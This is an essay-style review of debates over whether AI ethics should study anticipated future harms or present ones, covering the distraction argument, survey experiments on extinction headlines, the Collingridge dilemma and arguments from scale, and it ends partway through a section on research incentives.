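In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar discusses several objections to studying harms in advance. Of those that concern knowledge, he finds most compelling the objection that such study tends to slip into technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties dictate its effects on society. A determinist might reason that because software can limit what people see to opinions they already hold, it will do so. This ignores users who look elsewhere, companies that change the software and governments that regulate it.

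The effects of ordinary technology clearly depend on institutions and users. A biased hiring program, for example, would do different amounts of harm depending on whether recruiters followed its scores, ignored them or used them only to break ties.

Lazar describes some writers on human extinction as believing that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless some profound discovery came first, and that we can know this without knowing anything about the world it would enter. A powerful enough machine might indeed make institutions irrelevant, but this needs its own argument about what the machine could do and what it would pursue. Nobody can argue this way about a few companies using AI agents to dominate markets, because that harm consists largely of what institutions do.

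The dependence on institutions is a problem for research on present harms too. An audit of an algorithm in one hospital is evidence about that hospital, and an auditor who warns other hospitals is assuming that their staff use the algorithm in a similar way. Few ethics papers draw on deployed systems, and many rely on a bigger assumption. A typical researcher who measures bias on a standard dataset and warns of unfair hiring is making an inference about employers nobody has observed. Even when a harm is thoroughly documented, anyone who proposes a remedy is predicting that it will work. If ethicists could use only what they had observed, they could describe harms but could hardly advise anyone about them.

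Harms are also easier to prevent because laws, prices and habits help determine a technology's effects. If the technology alone determined them, people could avoid a bad effect only by stopping the technology. The other influences give people more places to intervene, and Lazar sees finding those places as the purpose of looking ahead.

### Bad forecasts and useful ethics

The third premise, that forecasts are poor, is mostly right. Lazar accepts that people struggle to say anything about the future that is well grounded, testable and useful, except about broad trends and narrow quantities. He adds that futurists rarely hold themselves accountable for their past predictions.

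Genetics is a good test of whether poor forecasts make ethical work useless, because enough time has passed to check. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, recall a 1999 lecture in which the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. A 23-year-old would take a battery of genetic tests and, based on the results, receive drugs to lower cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. In 2010, sequencing a person's genome still had little effect on their care. Holtzman and Marteau had argued in 2000 that the new genetics would not transform how doctors identify or prevent common diseases. They were closer to the truth, but a reader at the time could not have been sure whom to believe.

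Meanwhile, the Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including what employers and health insurers should be allowed to do with genetic information. King and colleagues credit this work with helping to produce suitable guidelines and legislation, even though the expected dates for medical advances were wrong. They don't demonstrate this, but it is plausible, because insurers had a motive to want customers' test results whether or not medicine improved by 2010.

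The history of "grey goo" is less encouraging. In 1986 Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms, and described grey goo as tiny machines that might copy themselves until they had consumed the world. He later acknowledged that manufacturing at this scale doesn't require self-copying machines. King and colleagues think the scenario probably drew ethicists' attention away from a problem they now study, the toxicity of nanomaterials.

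Collins was wrong about the date and the benefits, but people working on the ethics of genetics had identified a real conflict of interest. The grey goo scenario relied on a mechanism that the technology didn't need. The first premise is therefore too strong, because early ethical work can still be useful after a bad forecast if it correctly identifies who would have the motive and means to cause harm. It is much less likely to be useful if it gets that wrong.

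### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The best-known version of the argument also came from nanotechnology. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Many ethicists responded, and some wrote about immortality, mind-reading and brain implants that would give people new powers.

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) accused speculative ethicists of starting to treat a possibility as a fact without acknowledging the change. They begin a sentence with an "if", introducing something that might conceivably happen, and by the end they present its consequence as demanding attention now.

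Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing altogether, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder. This version assumes that the research will succeed fairly soon, which nobody has shown. He found the same pattern in proposals to change criminal law so that courts could hold intelligent machines responsible.

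Extrapolation makes it easier to forget that a future technology is hypothetical. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on implants that let completely paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The patients managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020.

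The projected speed depends heavily on what "similar" means. If patients had kept gaining the same number of bits each year, they would have reached about 22 letters a minute in 2020, far slower than speech. If their speed had kept multiplying at the same rate as since 2002, it would have passed 1,000 letters a minute by about 2013, faster than most people talk. Nordmann's more basic objection was that no trend led from picking out letters through effort to transmitting thoughts, because scientists and philosophers still disagreed about whether a thought can be found in a single brain.

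He did not object to every claim about the future. He contrasted the literature on nanotechnology with the debate on global warming, where people also said "if current trends continue" but used the phrase to ask whether the trends were real and how to stop them, not to propose an ethics for life under water. He was also happy for philosophers to use far-fetched stories to explore what people value, provided they didn't mistake the stories for forecasts. For emerging technologies he recommended "vision assessment", which asks how credible a promise is, whether it would solve an acknowledged problem and what it reveals about the present.

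Nordmann is less convincing about the burden of proof. He criticised a 2006 passage in which Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann read this as inferring "the odds are even" from "we can't be sure", and compared the shift in the burden of proof to creationists' tactics. Bostrom does come close to treating the two possibilities alike in part of the passage, but he concluded only that human-level AI by 2050 was worth considering, which was good advice given the progress in AI since then.

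### Roache's reply and what followed

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She called speculation a red herring, arguing that ethicists should work on whatever would do most for what matters, whether or not the problem is current or likely. In her view, a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be terrible enough.

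Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this view ignores the value of the work ethicists would otherwise have done. Their main example was deep-brain stimulation. Doctors already used it to treat Parkinson's disease, and it could also alter a patient's mood or even personality, but ethicists mostly overlooked it while they discussed machines that might read minds.

Nordmann and Rip conceded that speculation "is part of how ethics works and has to work". They wanted less of it, and they wanted somebody to check the promises made for nanotechnology, since few people had any incentive to do so. By then their position was fairly close to Roache's. Both require rough judgments of probability and importance. Roache needs some idea of how unlikely a catastrophe is to compare it with a current problem, and Nordmann and Rip need some idea of how much would change if a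 promise came true to decide whether it deserves a check.

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, objects that Nordmann treats anticipation as an attempt to know what is coming. Prediction is only one of four approaches Urueña distinguishes. Another, the "critical-hermeneutic" approach, looks at how people imagine a future and what they take for granted. Nordmann's own vision assessment would count as anticipation in this broader sense. Urueña's distinction answers Nordmann's criticism of the word, but doesn't remove the need for estimates. A regulator might learn a lot from a study of who benefits when companies promise superhuman agents, but still wouldn't know whether to prepare for such agents.

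Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, distinguishes foundational moral philosophy from applied ethics. In foundational work, an extreme example can be a fair test of a principle that is supposed to hold in extreme circumstances. In applied ethics, unrealistic examples are harder to justify. The Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* discusses one, an imaginary pill that is completely safe and cures fatigue. Asking whether a surgeon should have to take it may clarify what surgeons owe their patients, but a hospital could do little with the answer, because actual pills have side effects. This is the best support for the first premise, since practical advice does need facts, and an author who stipulates the facts that matter most can't offer much of it.

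### Waiting improves knowledge but reduces control

The main difficulty with waiting is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. By the time people know what a technology does, companies have invested in it, customers rely on it and change is expensive. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) describes an ethical version of this dilemma, in which ethics comes either too early, with claims too speculative to trust, or too late to have much influence.

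If ethicists wait for ten years of data before studying AI agents and market power, they will have much better evidence than they have now. But by then banks and shops may have rebuilt their systems around two or three suppliers, and a problem that would have been easy to fix at the start might require breaking up those suppliers.

The dilemma shows that waiting for observations can make a bad technology harder to remove, which the argument for studying only what can be observed leaves out. But it doesn't make early forecasts more reliable. People who act early, when they know least, may solve the wrong problem or entrench a bad rule that is just as hard to remove.

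One common response is to build technology that people can easily change later. De Jong doubts that this is enough, because designers still have to foresee what might need changing, and in practice "flexibility" often amounts to a periodic review. Some dangers also come from what the technology is meant to do. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and no adjustable setting would fully remove that risk.

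Waiting to study a technology's harms is riskier when the technology spreads quickly. Lazar thinks early ethical work is most appropriate when progress is rapid, research might reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some way to influence them. For AI, he considers speed of deployment the contentious condition, because Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that technologies usually take a long time to get from research into products. If they are right, there is more time to watch and respond. Lazar replies that software can spread unusually fast. Google's original search method took about five years to get from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010 Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million people within months.

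Both could be right about different harms. A fraudster can use a new voice-cloning program on the day it comes out, but a hospital that wants software to take over diagnosis first has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. Waiting is more reasonable for harms that depend on slow organisations like the hospital than for harms that depend only on access to a program.

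### Conditional claims

The other main reply is that researchers can study future harms without predicting which systems will exist. They can ask what would follow if systems gained some ability while institutions stayed roughly as they are. Lazar recommends asking such questions about plausible extensions of current AI. He calls the range of futures that people can understand well enough the "technological horizon".

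He applies this to AI agents. If agents could reliably carry out long tasks for people, and a few large platforms still dominated the digital economy, then agents would tend to concentrate power further. This conditional claim can be true even if reliable agents never arrive. It also doesn't imply that concentration is inevitable, because a law or a rival product might counteract the tendency.

A conditional claim still needs a reliable link between the "if" and the "then". Some people warned that if language models could produce convincing text cheaply, fake content would destroy democratic institutions. The models arrived, but the predicted destruction did not follow. A claim that one thing makes another more likely is harder to refute, sometimes so hard that it can't be tested. Someone who claims that the spread of AI agents makes market concentration more likely can stand by that claim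 even if markets stay competitive, because a more likely outcome may still not occur. A useful conditional claim therefore has to specify a mechanism that somebody can check, for example that customers won't be able to take their agents' records to a rival company.

The assumption about institutions also becomes less reliable the further ahead one looks. Current competition law is a sensible guide to the next few years but not to the 2050s, especially if AI helps to change it.

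Researchers also can't study every conditional claim, because there are infinitely many. What would happen if agents could run a shop deserves attention before what would happen if agents could read minds, mainly because agents are more likely to become able to run a shop. The probability of the condition usually affects whether research on a claim is worth funding, even though it doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

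### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, a harm would cost 100 units and has a probability of 0.2, and early work on it would cost 10. If the work would avert the harm in 40% of the cases where it would otherwise arise, it saves 100 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 on average, so it isn't worth doing. At 60%, it saves 12 and is worth doing.

Changing the probability of the harm can reverse the decision too:

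| Probability of the harm | Average saving if work averts 40% of cases | Average saving if work averts 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 18 |

The work is worth doing wherever the saving is above 10. So two people who agree about the size of the harm and the cost of the work can still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the harm has a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.3. Few people could justify choosing one figure over the other for a harm that has never happened. The two could also disagree about whether the work would succeed. Nordmann's criticism of neglected "ifs" is mainly about the probability of the harm, while Ng's claim that nobody can yet work on the problem productively is about the chance of success, which he would put near zero.

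The calculation also shows how the asymmetry of certainty favours work on present harms. If a harm of the same size is certain to continue, work costing 10 is worthwhile as soon as it averts more than 10% of it, whereas work on the uncertain harm has to succeed in more than half of the cases. This advantage is large, but a future harm could be large enough to outweigh it. Roache's point about unlikely catastrophes applies here. A harm of 10,000 with a probability of 0.002 gives the same average savings as the original example. But hardly anyone can tell a probability of 0.002 from one of 0.0002, and at the lower figure even the more effective work would save only 1.2 on average, much less than its cost of 10.

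The comparison so far has been between early work and doing nothing. Suppose people could instead wait, and spend the same 10 only if the harm appeared. They would spend it in one case out of five, or 2 on average. If late work still averted 30% of the harm, it would save 6 on average, for a net gain of 4. Early work that averts 60% has a net gain of only 2, so waiting would be better even though late work is half as effective. Early work would be better only if late work averted less than 20% of the harm. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to think late work might be that ineffective, but whether it is will vary by technology.

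Early work may also have other uses. If these were worth 3, the work that averts 40% of cases would be worth doing after all, since 8 + 3 is more than 10. According to *The relationship between speculation and translation in bioethics*, speculation can help people see a current issue differently, or be a first step towards practical work. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that it can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. These benefits would be hard to quantify, but others are more concrete. For example, a method for supervising a future AI whose work nobody can fully check might also catch mistakes made by today's programming assistants.

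But the side effects can also be bad. King and colleagues worry that grand claims about remaking human nature could turn people against regenerative medicine, the attempt to repair damaged tissue with stem cells, and so discourage treatments that would help patients. If early work did 3 units of damage like this, even the version that averts 60% of cases would no longer be worth doing.

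## The argument that attention to future harms takes attention from present ones

Even if researchers can study some future harms well, doing so might take too much time away from people whom AI systems are already hurting. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. People usually use it against talk of human extinction, but they also use it against research on machine rights, and it could apply to any future harm.

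The full argument has four premises:

1. The attention, money and skilled people available for work on AI harms are limited.
2. Work on future harms, and talk about them, uses up part of that supply.
3. Present harms are certain and fall mostly on people with little power, so they have the stronger claim.
4. Talk of powerful future AI also helps the companies that sell AI, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating their existing products.

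Therefore, researchers, journalists and politicians should give future harms much less attention.

### From the pause letter to the *Nature* editorial

The argument became prominent in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who all objected to the letter.

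The four replied in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

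In May 2023, AI professors and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial published in *Nature* that June, responded with two main objections. The first was that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to develop it, which helps companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second was that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, told *Nature* that industry leaders were in effect deciding who counted as an expert through their open letters.

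Kak's colleague Sarah Myers West said that focusing on controlling systems that don't exist yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon", when biased outputs and leaks of private information need attention now. The AI Now Institute republished her remarks. A House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the committee and applies the argument globally, arguing that rich countries worry about future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering elsewhere.

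People still make the argument. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told a conference in November 2025 that nobody needs an AI that kills everyone in ten years to see today's damage from unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power.

The premise about certainty and power is the best supported of the four. In the Netherlands, for example, the tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused families of fraud, then demanded repayments that pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. This case is enough to show that such harms occur, and most of the disagreement is about the other premises.

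### The algorithmic blind spot

Rahulrajan Karthikeyan and Moses Boudourides offer the most developed recent version of the argument in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, from April 2026. They criticize research on whether machines could have moral status or rights, and they don't discuss extinction. They say AI ethics has a blind spot when three things happen together: debates about future machines become at least as prominent as research on documented harm, people treat documented harm as a technical defect rather than an injustice, and people treat the possible suffering of machines as urgent while putting off dealing with actual human suffering.

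Unlike most people who make the argument, they looked for evidence in publication databases, comparing research on moral status with research on reducing bias.

| | Moral status and robot rights | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10.3 |

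Karthikeyan and Boudourides see a misalignment because scholars write about the two subjects equally often while institutions treat them very differently. But the difference favours work on present harms. If speculation about robots were draining money and political attention from work on bias, we would not expect work on bias to have three times as many grants per publication and seven times as many policy documents. Elsewhere they describe research on harms to people as comparatively underfunded, but their own figures contradict this, at least in this comparison. It might still be underfunded relative to the harm that biased systems do.

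The remaining complaint is that scholars write too much about robots. Even this is hard to turn into an argument about distraction, since a philosopher who stopped writing about machine consciousness might take up free will rather than hiring software. Karthikeyan and Boudourides deny that their results show one kind of work displacing the other. Their paper therefore makes a careful case about moral priorities, but its data are, if anything, evidence against the premise that work on future harms uses up a limited supply of attention.

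### What frightening headlines do to concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned some participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject.

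Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. This table gives the average effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
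|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers in the last three rows are positive, but they should be negative if frightening headlines distracted people from present harms. Participants who read about extinction took it a little more seriously and, if anything, seem to have become slightly more worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

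The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, deserves attention even though it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051 after correction). Such corrections make real effects easier to miss, and here the mistake to avoid is missing a real distraction. But the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement, found a small rise instead. The P-value for that rise (0.45 before correction) implies a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second study looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

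Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found that messages about extinction don't capture the public's attention very well. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is about extinction. Several of the researchers work for advocacy organisations, which presumably want to know which messages work.

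These results are good evidence that public concern about one harm can grow without reducing concern about another. They are much weaker evidence about things that are limited, such as space on a newspaper's front page or a parliamentary committee's time, because participants could rate two harms nine out of ten without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. They also measured the effect of one short reading session, while critics are worried about years of coverage. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

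### Committees, conferences and company rules

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at some of those institutions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They divided the distraction argument into the causal claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for it. For each claim, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether such an effect would distract from present harms. They found most of the claims unsupported.

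Their political examples are mainly American. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that politicians hadn't abandoned present harms, but they might have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. The veto example is also out of date, because Newsom signed a law on frontier models in September 2025. Silva and Oduro cite that law as a sign that political attention has shifted towards catastrophic risk.

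Silva and Oduro have a better example in the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which set out the capabilities that would require a company to add safeguards or stop. The frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, however severe, though NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. This is clear evidence of unequal attention, but showing distraction would also require reason to think that the companies would have written thresholds for discrimination if they had worried less about weapons, and they might have written nothing.

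Counts of papers present the same difficulty, because a field's share can fall without the field shrinking. As safety grew, ethics kept its share of conference papers overall, but its share fell at the machine-learning and language conferences, to 4.2% in 2025. Suppose a funder makes ten grants a year, eight for ethics and two for safety, and a new donor then pays for ten more in safety. The share for ethics falls from 80% to 40%, although no ethicist has lost a grant. The new money has displaced ethics only if the donor would otherwise have given it to ethics, or if ethicists have left the field because of it.

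Some work also addresses both present and future harms. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article by Brauner and Chan, two researchers who helped to organise the extinction statement, traces both to common causes. One is that developers can't reliably specify what they want. The American health algorithm that under-referred Black patients used past spending to estimate need, although hospitals had spent less on Black patients. Brauner and Chan think a much more capable system with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous for a similar reason. Another cause is commercial pressure to release products before anyone has tested them properly. Independent audits would help to reduce both present and future harms.

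But present and future harms that share a cause may still need different remedies, and Brauner and Chan admit that the work on them sometimes differs. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. This might help people who use today's chatbots a lot, but do little or nothing to stop a more powerful system from escaping control. Anyone with the budget for only one project would have to choose which of these problems to work on.

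### Whether a warning advertises the product

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who warns that targeted advertising can control how people vote has accepted the advertising company's sales pitch. If the advertisements barely work, the critic has made the company look more powerful than it is and missed the simpler complaint that it overcharges its customers.

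In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023) made a related complaint about the extinction statement. She thought it useful to people with money in AI because it creates urgency about something nobody can disprove. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement shortly after suggesting that European regulation might force his company to leave Europe. The proposed rules dealt with privacy, copyright and police use of AI, which are all present concerns.

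A warning about a future capability promotes it when it leaves people thinking the capability is nearer or more likely than the evidence suggests. A conditional claim, such as that AI agents would concentrate power if they could reliably run a business, doesn't imply that they will be able to. But people tend to drop the "if", as Nordmann complained, and an investor may remember only that serious people expect agents to run businesses. Researchers can reduce that danger by reporting how often current agents fail before asking what would happen if they stopped failing, and by relying on independent tests rather than company announcements.

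Research on present harms can be criti-hype too. An ethicist who says that emotion-recognition software exposes people's private feelings assumes that the software can recognise them. If it can't, the harm is that employers and police are basing decisions on meaningless results.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as such talk was increasing. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both, which is plausible, since investors could use the product themselves. They also point out that the tobacco and energy industries played down the dangers of their products, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. Brauner and Chan add that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics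 outside the industry.

This weakens the claim that extinction talk is an industry ploy, but a company could welcome vague worry about the distant future while resisting rules for its current products. Altman's conduct in 2023 at least fits that description. Even so, a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, not to think it false. Burglary, for example, is a real risk even though makers of security cameras profit from fear of it.

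The *Nature* editors' complaint about who gets to speak is also valid, because a summit has a limited number of seats, whatever one thinks about investment. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), they asked that the then-forthcoming British summit on AI include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities it has harmed. Governments could include both groups without dropping extinction from the agenda.

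### The argument from scale

People who put future catastrophes first usually reply that those harms would be far worse. When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues no longer matter once everyone is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the threat of a greater intelligence replacing humans is more serious than bias and discrimination.

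*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) gives a more careful version, developed from *Nature and the machines*, an earlier reply to the *Nature* editorial. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues from the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this principle when they investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

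Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. After NASA officials objected, the engineers' managers overruled the warning. NASA's management claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed thought the rate was nearer 1 in 100. Price accuses the *Nature* editors of similarly dismissing warnings from leading AI researchers, and questioning the researchers' motives, without considering the consequences of being wrong. He thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the risk must meet an exceptionally high standard of proof.

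He suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten humanity. Airlines have about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or around one accident in 10 million flights, which he would treat as an upper limit. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If the limit applied to each new model and companies released 100 a year, the annual risk could reach 1 in 100,000, the figure NASA's managers claimed for a single shuttle launch.

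Price's principle also isn't enough to support the argument from scale. It is a good answer to an editorial that tells people to stop talking about a risk, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on that risk. A hospital that takes the risk of fire seriously will install alarms and hold drills, but it won't close the cancer ward to pay for more alarms. Price wants people to care about both short-term and long-term risks, and accepts that limited money will force choices.

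Price also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. If tiny probabilities count, one could rule out almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

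A median of guesses is still a guess, though. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI could make immediate harms, poverty and climate change relatively more important.

Some critics reject the ranking itself. Silva and Oduro say that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is judging, and that racism against Black people is already catastrophic. Others accept the ranking but want evidence of urgency. According to *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and executives who really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have shut down their data centres. That is a fair challenge to those executives, but if a disaster takes a long time to prevent, the work can be urgent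 long before the disaster is imminent. Brauner and Chan thought that twenty years would be short notice for building global institutions to govern AI.

### Justice that never arrives

Roytburg and Miller describe the moral objection to the argument from scale as "deferred justice", the postponement of fairness until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. Nobody could ever say that those risks had been dealt with, because there would always be another model with another small chance of disaster. Someone refused a job by biased software would therefore have to wait indefinitely for fair treatment.

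The objection is decisive against a rule that future catastrophes must always come first. It is less effective against giving them a share of funding, because a funder that reserved a quarter of its money for future harms wouldn't postpone everything else forever. The same objection applies to a rule that present harms must always come first, because there will always be some documented injustice and nobody would ever work on future harms.

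The organisation that did the harm has a better reason not to wait. The Dutch tax authority has an obligation to the families it wrongly accused, and it can't meet that obligation by funding research on superintelligence, however many future lives the research might save. The government responsible for the tax authority shares the obligation, but a university researcher who had nothing to do with the accusations is freer to choose a subject. Mitchell would probably add that this freedom is easiest to enjoy for people who aren't being harmed.

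### What each side would have to show

To show that extinction talk distracts institutions, critics would need to compare institutions that took up the subject with similar ones that didn't. They could check whether funders, newspapers or parliamentary committees that took it up in 2023 then fell behind the others in their work on present harms. They could also track individual researchers. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields, so critics should be able to find out how many moved from ethics to safety and whether anyone replaced them. To support the claim about hype, they could check whether investment rose after prominent warnings in a way that product launches don't explain.

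Defenders of work on future harms would have to show either that it attracts money and people that would not otherwise have gone to work on present harms, or that it is at least as valuable as the work it displaces. To show the second, they would need a rough probability for the future harm, some reason to think that early work would reduce that harm, and a limit on the resources such work can use.

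People who want AI ethics itself to turn towards the future have the harder task. They can't rely on Hoes and Gilardi's findings about public concern, because a field with a fixed number of researchers has limited time to divide between topics. An ethicist who spends next year studying AI agents and market power can't spend that time auditing a hospital's software. Unless new people join the field, supporters of the shift would have to name the work on present harms that they are willing to lose. Losing another fairness algorithm tested on a standard dataset would probably matter much less than losing an audit of a system in use.

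## How training, evidence standards, funding and publishing favour present problems

An ethicist who decided to study future harms would still need data, a method, a salary and somewhere to publish. All of these are usually easier to find for a harm that has already happened. AI ethics could therefore favour present problems even if most ethicists thought it shouldn't. Winning the arguments about knowledge and distraction might then change less than people hope.

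There is decent evidence that these pressures exist, but it is harder to show that they cause the imbalance. The main studies rely on interviews and counts of papers, and none compares researchers who face these pressures with similar researchers who don't.

### Data that exist only after release

Reviewers who ask every author for data will accept more papers on present harms, even if they have no opinion about the future. Auditors need a system to audit, interviewers need people who have dealt with it, and records of its decisions accumulate only once an organisation uses it. Someone who suspects that AI agents will help landlords coordinate rents can't gather any of this evidence until landlords have the agents.

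That can't be the whole explanation, because most ethics papers at the big conferences don't have such data either. Many instead report how a model scored on a standard dataset. A researcher can do this without victims, but only if somebody has defined the harm precisely enough to score it. Bias in hiring has datasets, accepted measures and earlier results to beat. Someone studying landlords' agents would have to build a simulation and persuade reviewers that it resembled a housing market.

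No data exist on future systems, and it is plausible but not certain that reviewers reject papers for this reason. A good test would be to give reviewers pairs of papers of similar quality, one on a documented harm and one on an undocumented harm, and compare the scores.

AI safety has the same shortage of data. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the movement's concerns may arise only in the future and so "remain inaccessible to study", which leaves the movement with little feedback on its strategies. Yet safety research has grown quickly, so a lack of data doesn't stop a field from looking ahead if its members accept other kinds of evidence.

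### How computer scientists learn to look ahead

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly on AI, and all did applied research that had led or could lead to systems for the general public.

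All 20 believed that researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time doing so, and four said they spent none. They thought about consequences when a grant application, ethics board or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Eighteen had seen unintended consequences after testing or releasing their work. One had put a demonstration online, expecting few visitors, and received more than a million inputs designed to expose its faults.

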